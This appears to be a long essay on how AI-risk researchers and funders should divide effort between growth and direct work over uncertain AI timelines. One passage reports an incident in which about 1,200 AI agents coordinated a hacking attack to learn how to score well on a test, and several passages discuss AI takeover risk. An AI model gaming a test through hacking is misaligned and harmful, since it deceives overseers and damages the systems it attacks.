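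Some people think that early work on AI welfare is making a similar mistake. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AI systems are not conscious and that a system trained to believe it might have rights would be much harder to control. He objects in particular to a document that Anthropic uses to train Claude, which says that Claude's moral status is deeply uncertain. When Claude then expresses uncertainty about its moral status, he argues, it is repeating its training and provides no evidence of an inner life. That point holds whether or not AI systems can be conscious. His confidence that they are not is harder to justify, since he accepts that the science of consciousness is unsettled. But if he is right, Shulman and Bostrom did more harm the more influence they had.

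Even with hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether a field took the right direction. *Superintelligence* and much of the research around it treated advanced AI as an agent that pursues goals. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, argued that there was often little need for such agents and that companies were more likely to build many separate AI services. For a few years he seemed right, because the first popular language models answered requests and had no lasting goals. Then companies turned the models into agents. In the incident at the AI company Hugging Face this year, as Suleyman describes it, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while coordinating a hacking attack to learn how to score well on a test. If the whole field had stopped studying goal-directed agents in 2023, it would have had to start again.

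One reply to the objection is to choose directions that people can reverse. If the researchers change direction at the start but notice a mistake and go back within two years, they lose 20 researcher-years instead of 100. The expected gain from changing early then rises from 20 to 52, while the expected gain from waiting until year five rises only from 40 to 43, so changing early is now better. If mistakes take five years to correct, both plans have an expected gain of 40.

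FHI reversed course when it moved away from human enhancement. Forethought tried to leave itself the same freedom by saying at its launch that it was not confident it had chosen the best way to frame its work, and that its senior researchers could follow their own views about what mattered. Such statements help, but they are easy to make. A small institute can change its topic in a year. Changing direction is much harder for a field in which hundreds of people have built careers on one approach, and harder still for a government that has passed laws. China, for example, kept its one-child policy until 2015. Anthropic could end a research programme on model welfare quite easily, but a country that had given AI systems legal rights might find it very difficult to take them back.

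Another reply is to do enough object-level research to find out whether the new direction is good. Ord made this exception himself. Suppose five of the 100 researchers spend the first year investigating the proposed direction, and this raises the chance of choosing correctly from 60 to 80 per cent. If the field then changes course, with 900 researcher-years left, the expected gain is 54, or 49 after subtracting the five researchers' time. That is better than either changing immediately or waiting until year five, even if nobody ever corrects a mistake. But this only works if a year of research can provide the missing information. Five people could learn a lot in a year about how to inspect a mining robot, but they probably could not find out whether AI systems are conscious. Anthropic acknowledges in *Exploring model welfare* that scientists don't agree on how to approach that question.

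80,000 Hours argues against leaving more speculative questions until later, because nobody really knows which risks will turn out to be most urgent or when it will be best to act on each. On its own this argument is weak, since the same ignorance makes early work likely to focus on the wrong problems. 80,000 Hours is more convincing when it recommends that some people look ahead while most continue with known problems, so that the field is prepared for a wider range of futures.

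This makes finding neglected questions safer than most other kinds of course setting. If five researchers leave to study a new question and drop it after two years, the field loses at most ten researcher-years, and the other 95 people carry on. The danger grows when the people who raise a question also insist on an answer. In 1968 it was reasonable to ask whether farmers could feed a rapidly growing population. Ehrlich was certain they could not, and his certainty helped make harsh policies seem necessary.

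## Growth, skill-building and research that must be done in sequence

In 2014 Ord guessed that an extra hour of early movement building, which means persuading others to give time or money to a cause, could well produce a hundred hours of labour later. The return comes from compounding. If the researcher with a year to spend on space law uses it to teach a course, some of her students may join the field, and a few of those will later teach courses themselves. Money compounds too, but more slowly. Ord expected investments to earn a few per cent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. He thought a movement could grow by more than 10 per cent a year until it had reached most of the people who were easy to interest.

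### What an hour of recruiting returns

If a movement grows at a steady rate g, one hour put into growth now becomes (1 + g)^t hours after t years.

| Growth per year | 5 years | 10 years | 12 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 20 per cent | 2.5 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 95 |
| 40 per cent | 5.4 | 29 | 57 | 4,500 |

At 20 per cent growth a year, one hour of work takes about 25 years to become Ord's hundred hours. That suited a plan which placed most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away. His latest median date for transformative AI is 12 years off, by which time one hour would have become about nine.

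The formula treats an hour of recruiting like money in a savings account that is withdrawn once, at the end. This undervalues recruits, who work every year. Suppose a field of 100 people grows by 20 a year, and 25 of the 100 spend their time recruiting. If their efforts explain all the growth, each year of recruiting brings in 0.8 of a person, who then works in every later year. If the newcomers also spend a quarter of their time recruiting, one hour of recruiting leads to about 6 hours of work over five years, 32 over twelve and 100 over eighteen.

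But fields also grow without recruiting. If half the newcomers would have come anyway, perhaps because they read about ChatGPT in the news, the twelve-year return falls from 32 hours to about 9. Training time lowers it too, since recruits who need two years of training before they can do anything useful have only ten of the twelve years left to work. With these invented numbers, recruiting is still a good use of time, but Ord's figure is several times too high for anyone who expects the crucial events within twelve years.

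### Ceilings and the cost of speed

The 4,500 in the table also shows how exponential projections can become unrealistic, because no field keeps growing at 40 per cent a year for 25 years. Ord expected growth to level off once the most interested people had joined. He suggested that if this happens early, growth is better thought of as a single lasting improvement, such as an increase in a charity's annual fundraising from $10,000 to $1 million.

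A ceiling on a field's size reduces the value of early recruiting. Suppose a field of 1,000 people grows by 20 per cent a year and can never exceed 10,000. It reaches that limit in 12 to 13 years. A campaign that adds 100 people at the start brings the date forward by about six months, and after that the field is no bigger than it would have been without the campaign. This matters most to someone planning for several decades, because if transformative AI arrives in ten years, the field will not have reached its ceiling.

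Ord also saw reasons not to grow as fast as possible. A movement that expands quickly may fill up with people who have little to contribute, drift away from its original values or fall apart. The first two dangers are linked to the share of newcomers, which rises with the growth rate. If nobody leaves a field that grows by 20 per cent a year, about one person in six will have joined in the past year. At 40 per cent, the share is about two in seven. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach around 50 within a year, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). If it succeeds, at least 30 of the 50 will have been there for less than a year.

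Some people think the damage has already begun in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has supplied many AI safety researchers. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, a criticism of the Centre for Effective Altruism, argues that members ask how to do the most good less sincerely than they used to, and that dilution and rigidity are now real problems. This is one person's impression, and older members of growing movements often feel this way. Testing it would require comparing the work of earlier and later recruits.

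Suppose a movement can grow safely at 20 per cent a year, or at 30 per cent with some risk of collapse. Faster growth gives a larger expected size only if that risk stays below about 8 per cent a year, since 1.3 × 0.92 is roughly 1.2. Movements have come close to this kind of failure. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, a charitable fund that had quickly become a major source of money for AI safety collapsed with it. Some organisations lost grants they had already planned around.

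### How fast AI safety has grown

The most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its author listed 115 organisations, looked at their websites and estimated the staff of each. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), by the same author, estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. At that time 80,000 Hours also gave a figure of 300 for the whole field, but one reader of the 2022 count pointed out that this figure seemed to come from a single online directory.

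The two counts, taken at face value, give annual growth of 26 per cent for the technical field and 40 per cent for the whole field. Some of the increase in non-technical staff may only reflect a longer list of organisations. The author's estimate of 21 per cent a year for technical staff since 2010 is probably too low, because it assumes that every organisation had its present staff from the year it opened, which overstates the field's past size.

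Both counts also leave out people who work on AI safety at organisations without that label, and rely on guesses about the rest. A member of one Californian research centre said it had about 18 technical staff, but the list gave 10. A Cambridge institute was listed with 25 people, perhaps a quarter of whom worked on relevant questions.

The uncertainty is greatest for the AI companies. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The September 2025 headcount includes only about 105 people in total at the first three and none at xAI. Glass.ai's broader definition included temporary fellows and people who look for security flaws. Even so, Anthropic said Glass.ai's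 count of 119 for the company was far too low, but declined to give its own number.

Funding for AI safety has grown much faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund lists thirteen funders, whose totals add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of these numbers are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The 2026 total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI safety grants. Without that money, the 2026 total would still be nearly three times the 2025 total.

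If a movement's money triples while its staff grows by a quarter or two-fifths, another experienced researcher will help it more than another donor. Funders are short of staff too. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can do. It also says that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than the same money in two years. More than half of the funding expected for 2026 comes from this foundation, and FTX's collapse exposed the risk of depending so heavily on one funder.

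Nobody has made a comparable count for post-intelligence-explosion challenges. Forethought, the best-known group in this area, had eight people in the 2025 headcount. It published more than 20 papers in its first year, but says that many organisations with a similar focus no longer exist, including the Future of Humanity Institute, the Global Priorities Institute and a research team at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Funding is just as hard to measure. Manifund mentions a private fund for research on digital minds, but doesn't give its size. It also mentions a Transformative AI Fund, which expects to give $4 million in 2026. That fund's interests include governance after human-level AI, but most of the money will probably go to conventional AI safety.

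Growth rates mean little in a field this small. Two new researchers would make an institute of eight 25 per cent larger, and the closure of one institute could undo several years of growth.

### Looking back on Ord's advice

In January 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum featured Ord's essay again. Toby Tremlett, who selected it, asked whether the movement had divided its efforts well in the years since, or should have built up more money, power and general skills. Readers could say in a poll whether the movement should have put more into community growth and less into research over the past decade.

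Only three readers explained their votes. One leaned hesitantly towards growth. He thought the period had been a success on the whole, but argued that the movement still lacks the talent and power that big problems demand, and that projects which were recruiting people well had repeatedly lost staff and money to other work. Another wanted the movement to learn from the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to give up lucrative careers for more useful ones. The third said her answer depended mostly on her view that people who expect advanced AI very soon have too much influence on the discussion, which makes sense because growth is worth more to someone who expects to have longer to use it.

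The present shortage of experienced people is better evidence than three comments. In spring 2026, an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to complete AI safety research fellowships that year, about twice as many as the whole field had employed the previous September. Many are early in their careers, and organisations have too few senior researchers to train them. Money can't fix this quickly, because anyone with ten years' experience in 2026 had to start by 2016. More recruiting and training in the late 2010s would therefore probably have been worth some lost research. The case for more fundraising is weaker, because the field now has money that it struggles to spend.

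Recruiting and research were never entirely separate, though. In 2014 one reader replied to Ord that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about doing it attracts people who like to talk. *Superintelligence* supports this, since it was a work of research that also brought in money and supporters. The same reader added that doing research teaches things that planning does not, and that the movement might break up, or its members lose interest, before any delayed work began. Another reader said that early research makes up a larger share of the total. If most AI safety research happens more than twenty years from now but dangerous AI arrives in ten, only the small amount done early will exist by then.

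### Skills, reputation and influence

Recruiting adds people, while self-improvement makes the existing ones more effective. If training takes c years and raises the value of all later work by a fraction g, the extra value makes up for the lost time c/g years after the training ends. Suppose the researcher spends a year learning how satellites track objects in space, and this makes her later work 25 per cent more valuable. She will have made up the lost year four years after she finishes, so she gains nothing overall if she has only five years in total. If she has 12, she gains the equivalent of 1.75 years of work.

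Longer training must improve her work much more to be worthwhile. If she spends five of her 12 years on a doctorate and produces nothing useful during it, the doctorate must make her remaining work 71 per cent more valuable to break even. If she does half as much useful work as usual while she studies, the required increase is only 36 per cent. Short timelines are therefore a reason to prefer training on the job to long courses. They are also a reason to prefer skills that AI systems will not soon have, since a skill that becomes cheap to automate before she has used it much may never make up for the effort of learning it.

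Some training produces results very quickly. *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, a recruitment post by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, estimates that a new grant investigator would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The staff member had an obvious reason to make the job sound important, and the figure overstates the new employee's contribution, because without her the money would still exist and someone might spend it well later. But if the field can use money much better now than in a few years, making a grant even one year earlier is worth a good deal.

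Organisations can improve themselves too. In the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving ran a project to speed up its decisions. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides its main investigator, and the foundation approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Changes like this speed up every later grant, so they are worth the effort almost immediately, unless having fewer checks lets through too many bad grants.

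Ord considered it particularly important to lower the risk that an organisation collapses. When an institute closes, its current projects end, its researchers scatter, and the next group has to rebuild the habits and contacts that made it productive. Preventing this can take quite dull work, such as finding a second major donor or keeping a university's administrators happy.

Reputation and political influence usually take longer to make up for the time spent building them. An unknown researcher might need several years of good papers before a space agency asks for her advice. After that, an hour of her time could achieve more than months of work by someone the agency doesn't know. Ord counted influence as self-improvement, but political contacts often don't last. Ministers lose elections and officials change jobs, so influence with a particular government can disappear before anyone needs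 it. A reputation for sound judgement usually lasts longer.

### Stages that extra people cannot shorten

Ord compared serial depth to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. Research on a treaty for asteroid mining could have a similar order. Researchers would have to find out what a government can detect from a distance before they could design inspections, and they would have to design the inspections before they could work out which promises a treaty can enforce. If each of these three stages takes a year, the work takes three years however many people join.

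Most projects mix work that must happen in order with work that people can divide among themselves. If a project has s years of the first kind and p years of the second, then n people need at least s + p/n years. If s is 4 and p is 6, one person needs ten years, six people need five, and six hundred people still need slightly more than four.

Real teams do worse than the formula predicts because people have to talk to each other. Five people form 10 pairs, and 50 people form 1,225. Ord cites *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book by the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because the people trying to finish the work have to train the newcomers.

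Ord was less certain about serial depth than about any of his other considerations. He thought it obvious that nobody should save all research until the last possible year, but he didn't know how many years ahead research had to start. The examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most. He also didn't know how to weigh the benefit of starting early against the danger of working on the wrong problem.

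Two years may be too short for conceptual research, which tries to work out what a problem is and how to think about it. Its stages are usually harder to list in advance than those of a software project. For example, a researcher who asks how to divide votes among digital minds may first have to work out what counts as one mind, and her answer will determine what she should ask next. Other people then need time to find the mistakes. Having a hundred researchers try different definitions at once would help if the difficulty were finding a good one, but it would help much less if each definition's faults became clear only when someone tried to build on it.

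It's hard to measure how long such chains are. Five years passed between the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and OpenAI's use of the method to make GPT-3 follow instructions. But GPT-3 did not exist until 2020, so part of that time went to waiting for a suitable model. Almost half a century separates I. J. Good's description of an intelligence explosion from *Superintelligence*, but hardly anyone worked on the question for most of those years, so the gap is weak evidence of how quickly a determined group could have got from one to the other.

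Starting a sequence of research stages at the last moment is risky when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose a question needs five one-year stages. If researchers knew the deadline was 12 years away, they could wait seven years and still finish. But on Ord's current estimates, they have only about an 80 per cent chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives even if they start today, and a 50 per cent chance if they wait seven years. These figures don't include the time governments would need to negotiate and put the results into practice.

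Starting sequential research early need not take many people away from recruiting or training. One or two researchers can often handle the first stage, and a larger group would not finish it much sooner.

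## Models for dividing effort between early and late

One or two people may be enough to start a chain of research, but the rest of the field must choose between preparing for a problem that arrives in five years and preparing for one that arrives in fifty. Only quick results will help if the problem comes soon, while a later arrival leaves time to recruit and train people and wait for better information. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses two small models to compare these preparations, partly in reply to Ord. Its example is AI safety, but the models also apply to other problems of uncertain timing and difficulty, such as how to divide resources in space.

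### Returns when nobody knows how hard a problem is

Suppose the researcher with a year to spend on space law thinks a workable treaty could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. She has no reason to favour any of the four tenfold steps in that range, so she gives each a 25 per cent chance of containing the true figure. If the field does 100 researcher-years of work altogether, it has a 25 per cent chance of success. With 1,000 the chance is 50 per cent, and with 10,000 it is 75 per cent.

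Multiplying the effort by ten always adds the same amount, so the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort. If x is the total effort in researcher-years, then

chance of success = log₁₀(x / 10) / 4

and one more researcher-year adds about 0.11/x. In a field that will do 100 researcher-years of work, that is roughly a tenth of a percentage point. In a field that will do 1,000, it is a hundredth of a point.

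The total includes all the work that people will do before they need the solution. In this model, a year spent now on a question that thousands of people will study later is therefore worth little, even if hardly anyone studies it today. The width of the range of possible difficulties matters less. If the treaty's range spanned eight tenfold steps instead of four, one more year would be worth half as much. Cotton-Barratt expected such differences to be small and left them out of his simplified models.

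### Soon against later

Cotton-Barratt compared two cases. In the soon case, S, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015. In the later case, L, it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. The value of a little extra work aimed at either case is

v = p × n / r

where p is the probability of that case, n is the relevance factor of work done now, and r is the total relevant work that people will have done by the time AI arrives. Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives

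v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

A result above 1 favours work on the scenario in which the risk arrives soon. The effort ratio is inverted because each extra unit of effort is less valuable when total effort is higher.

He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for the inputs. The table also includes h, the work already done on each case, which he used in his other model.

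| Ratio | Colleagues' estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | eight estimates, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past effort, h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The median odds of 0.22 mean that the soon case had about an 18 per cent chance, assuming AI arrived in one of the two periods. Multiplying the medians (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) gives about 3.3, so extra work for the soon case was worth about three times as much as for the later case, although the soon case was much less likely.

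That figure is based on a handful of guesses from one institute, so it doesn't warrant much confidence. If the person who answered 1.4 for total effort was right, the result falls from 3.3 to 0.46 and favours the later case. Combining the lowest guess for every ratio gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

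Even a good estimate of average effort could mislead. Suppose the soon case will receive either 100 or 10,000 researcher-years of work, with equal probability. The average is 5,050, but an extra year has the same expected value as if the total were certain to be about 200, because nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that the total will be only 100.

### When work brings in more work

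The direct model assumes that a year of work now has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model makes the opposite assumption, that past work drives all future growth.

Suppose a field has done 100 researcher-years of work so far, and will reach 1,000 by an early deadline or 10,000 by a late one. In the direct model, an extra researcher-year now raises those totals to 1,001 or 10,001, so under the logarithmic rule it is worth about ten times as much if the deadline is early. In the growth model, the extra year makes the field 1 per cent larger from then on, which raises the totals to 1,010 or 10,100. Both totals rise by 1 per cent, so the extra year adds the same amount to the chance of success at either date.

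The amount of future work then drops out of the comparison. What matters is how large a share an extra year adds to the work already done:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The median guess was that the later case had received three times as much past work as the soon case. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives about 0.66, so work for the later case was worth about one and a half times as much as work for the soon case.

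Both models start from the same odds, but the direct model multiplies them by 15 and the growth model by 3. In the direct model, the work people will do before a late arrival makes today's contribution less important, while in the growth model today's contribution helps bring about that work.

Real fields lie between these two models, because some newcomers would have come anyway and growth eventually levels off. Cotton-Barratt deliberately chose models that err in opposite directions. He concluded that neither case was more valuable by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical one in the other. He also concluded that people preparing for a late arrival should put much of their effort into attracting others.

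### The argument from early arrival

Ord had advised people to build up the movement first and leave most object-level research for later. Cotton-Barratt replied that this neglects futures in which AI arrives before that research is done. Only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives in five years, while many more will have a chance to prepare if it takes 40.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a problem arrives in five years, after 500 researcher-years of work, and a 90 per cent chance that it arrives in thirty years, after 20,000 researcher-years. Dividing each probability by the effort gives 0.0002 for the early case and 0.000045 for the late one. An hour of research for the early case is therefore worth more than four times as much as an hour for the late case, although the early case is only one-ninth as likely.

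This doesn't refute Ord, because his alternative was an hour of recruiting. That hour is worth slightly more than an hour of research for the early case if it leads to five hours of research before the late date, but less if it leads to only three. Cotton-Barratt claimed only that the early-arrival argument might outweigh the benefits of recruiting. Because returns diminish, the argument supports moving some people into object-level research immediately much more strongly than it supports moving everyone.

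Early arrival also affects which research to do. Researchers with decades available can look for a solution that covers many kinds of AI, but Cotton-Barratt suggested that those with only a few years might do better to assume a particular kind and solve that case. The researcher in space law could assume that two countries lead in space technology and draft an agreement for them, even though the draft would be useless if five countries were involved.

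He thought people might avoid such work because it will probably look foolish. If the early case has a 1 per cent chance, 99 times out of 100 the date will pass and the work will seem wasted. It's hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on that. He also saw a bias in the other direction, because people like close, concrete problems, but he guessed that the fear of looking foolish was stronger.

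The argument is weakest when a small effort can't achieve anything. Assuming logarithmic returns makes the first years of work the most valuable, which is reasonable if the problem might be easy. But suppose the researcher knows that a treaty will take at least 1,000 researcher-years, and the field can do only 500 before an early arrival. Her extra year then doesn't improve the chance of finishing in time. Cotton-Barratt warned that his conclusions depended heavily on logarithmic returns, and that people who know more about a problem's difficulty should model it directly.

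### The odds in 2026

Forecasts of AI have moved a long way since his colleagues made their guesses, but they still range over decades. The earliest dates come from forecasters who track AI's progress at coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because he now thought the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates after adding estimates based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

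Some forecasts made after METR's report on Anthropic give even shorter timelines. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, in two to three years. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He also admitted that he used some of his urgent language to make governments take AI more seriously. Todd found that when AI company leaders predicted something within six months, assuming it would take six to eighteen months would have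 worked quite well. Multiplying Hassabis's forecast by the same factor of one to three gives a range of two to nine years, although nobody has tested the rule on forecasts that far ahead.

Among the slower forecasts is that of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median date for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The date is later than others partly because the panel's definition is demanding. AGI must beat the top tenth of professionals in 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it.

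None of these milestones exactly matches Cotton-Barratt's "roughly human-level" AI, but they are close enough for a rough update. His "soon" case ends in 2035. Ord's forecast, with its median of 2038, implies about a 40 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2035 and roughly another 40 per cent in Cotton-Barratt's later period, which makes the two periods about equally likely.

Ord's essay for Forethought also breaks down by presidential term Kokotajlo's forecast, made last spring, of when AI will match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The forecast implies about a 70 per cent chance of such AI by 2035. For a slow forecast, the table uses a 25 per cent chance by 2035 and keeps Cotton-Barratt's other inputs unchanged.

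| Forecast | Odds, soon to later | Direct model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Slow forecast (assumed) | 0.33 | 5 | 1 |
| Ord, 2026 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | 2.3 | 35 | 7 |

The direct model favours the soon case whenever that case has more than about a 6 per cent chance, and the growth model does so above 25 per cent, so both favour it at even odds. The models disagree only between those two thresholds, and among these forecasts, only those near the slow end fall in that range.

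### The other inputs have aged too

Changing only the odds, and not the estimate of past work, exaggerates the case for early scenarios. In 2015 the median guess was that the later case had received three times as much work as the early one. Since then the AI safety field has grown to more than a thousand people, and much of their research concerns language models like those in use today. If the early case has now received twice as much work as the later one, the ratio of past work on the later case to past work on the early one is 0.5 instead of 3. At even odds, the growth model then gives 0.5 and favours the later case again.

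Ord sees signs of this shift. In his Forethought essay, he argues that governments and universities should do more to prepare for early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk hedge heavily against it and may even be betting on it. He adds that he can't be sure without knowing everything they work on. If he is right, the next researcher to join AI safety may do more good by preparing for a late arrival, while a government with no plans should start by preparing for an early one.

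The relevance ratio has probably risen because researchers can now experiment on systems that may be direct predecessors of AI that arrives in 2029, which they couldn't do in 2015, but they know much less about AI in 2060. Ord notes that even by 2035 there may be different leading companies, new core technologies and double-digit unemployment caused by AI.

The effort ratio could have risen or fallen. Safety researchers have far more money for the years before 2035, but a late arrival would give governments decades to join in, and AI systems could add an unknown amount of labour in both cases. Nobody has published updated estimates. No estimates ever existed for post-intelligence-explosion challenges, so the researcher in space law would have to supply every number herself.

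The boundary between soon and later is also out of date. It was set at twenty years, long enough for a whole research programme, but only nine of those years remain. If soon now means the next five years, Ord's one-in-five chance gives odds of about 0.3, close to the 0.22 of 2015. The original inputs would then yield 4.5 and 0.9, so the models give conflicting results again. Cotton-Barratt placed the boundary where he thought strategies would naturally divide, and said that others could move it. For someone choosing between a quick policy paper and a doctorate, five years is probably more useful than nine.

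### How fast to spend

Another group of models asks how quickly a funder should spend a fixed stock of money. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagined a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder can save, pay for safety research or buy influence over AI developers. The amount of money M and the stock of research R then change according to

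M′ = rM − spending on research − spending on influence

R′ = (spending on research)^0.3 − 0.03R

where the prime means the rate of change and r is the return on savings. The exponent 0.3 represents diminishing returns, so doubling research spending in a year produces only 1.23 times as much new research. The last term makes existing research lose 3 per cent of its value each year as it becomes outdated. Influence fades much faster, and half of it disappears in less than three years.

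Together, research and influence determine how prepared the world is. As preparation increases, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The best plan maximises the chance of success averaged over all the dates when AGI might arrive. To find it, Cook and Corlouer used optimal control, a branch of mathematics for choosing how to act over time. At each point in the best plan, a dollar adds as much to the chance of success whether the funder spends it on research, spends it on influence or saves it. Otherwise, the funder could raise that chance by moving money between these uses.

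The table shows roughly what share of capital the funder should have spent each year, on average, between 2022 and 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 per cent | 18 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Medium | 30 per cent | 12 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Hard | 35 per cent | 8 per cent | 5 to 6.5 per cent |

At the time, funders were spending at most about 3 per cent a year. In the hard case, funders should spend fastest if the wait is short and slowest if it is longer. Because of the S-shaped curve, small amounts of work achieve little when the world is badly prepared, so a funder with enough time should save until it can afford a large effort.

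The 3 per cent yearly loss is a favourable assumption for early research. Research done 30 years ahead keeps about 40 per cent of its value, whereas Ord thought specific research might keep less than a tenth. Cook, who chose the inputs, guessed that between 1 and 30 per cent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, and he set the rate near the optimistic end of that range.

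The model also has an optional fire alarm, a moment when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend part of the remaining money at once. With six months' warning and a tenth of the remaining money available to spend, the result improved by 36 per cent. Surprisingly, the alarm also made it better to spend faster beforehand, possibly because Cook expected rushed spending to buy very little new research but earlier research to make the final effort more productive. A reader later found an error that made the value of money spent after the alarm depend on whether amounts were entered in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results did not use the alarm.

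The main results also assume that one funder controls all the money. If there are several funders, each may respond to what the others do, and the plan may be wrong for any of them. The model leaves out research that the funder doesn't pay for, and Cook and Corlouer call this omission its biggest weakness. If universities and companies do a great deal of safety research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The results also depend on around 40 inputs, and Cook gave some of them only five minutes' thought.

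One of those inputs, the effective altruism movement's wealth, was soon out of date. Cook estimated it at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The paper came out on 24 October 2022, and FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks later. Cook had also used the movement's rising wealth to justify a 20 per cent yearly return on savings, but without Bankman-Fried's fortune, that wealth had grown only about 6 per cent a year since 2015. In this model, a lower return favours slower spending, though still faster than funders were spending at the time.

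In late November, Cook tested schedules against a wide range of inputs instead of a single guess for each. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year, far below the 35 per cent that drew the most attention. He warned that he had run few simulations.

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Dickens reached a similar figure with a much simpler model. In the model, donors decide once a decade how much of their money to spend on research. They don't know when AGI will come or how much research will make it safe, and if they have done too little when it arrives, everyone dies. If the median date for AGI is 2050, the optimal spending rate peaks at about 3 per cent a year. If the median is ten years away, the optimal rate is 5 per cent for the first decade, and if it is a century away, the optimal rate is zero for the first 50 years.

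These rates are lower than most of Cook and Corlouer's partly because money left over after AGI still has value in Dickens's model. In an earlier version it had none, and the recommended rates were much higher. In both models, a shorter wait calls for faster spending, but how much faster depends on what else the money could be used for. Neither model sets a firm limit on how much new money a field can absorb in a year, though this limit is now a serious problem for AI safety funders.

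### The same models with people instead of money

Both models have versions for labour, which come closer to Ord's question. In Cook and Corlouer's alternate model, a movement has a stock of people, skills and trust that initially grows by 40 per cent a year. The movement can use up some of this stock on direct work, but the results lose most of their value within a year. The recommended rate of use is at most about 3 per cent of the stock a year for median dates of 2040 and 2050, and between 5 and 10 per cent for a median of 2030. This largely agrees with Ord's advice to build first, though partly because the model assumes direct work goes out of date so quickly.

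Dickens got an even stronger result when a reader asked about labour. He supposed that the field had 1 per cent of the labour it would probably need, that recruiting returned 20 per cent a year and that the median date for AGI was 2050. In the model, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit until 2050, even though there was a 50 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before then, with none of the planned research done. This plan came out best because the field started so far short of the work it probably needed that early research would rarely be enough. With Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, some early research would be worth doing. Dickens wasn't sure he had represented workers correctly, since people who do research this year can also work next year.

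### What success is worth, and how much time safety needs

Cotton-Barratt's models treat success as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought's rough note on short timelines drops this assumption and multiplies any reduction in the risk of AI takeover by the value of the future that follows. Two researchers separately estimated that a future without takeover would be worth more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027, by 29 per cent in one estimate and 54 per cent in the other. Their main reason was that a small group would be less likely to seize power. Both gave lower values for 2045 than for 2035, as they thought China would be more likely to lead by then. They admitted that they could easily have ranked a different date best on another day.

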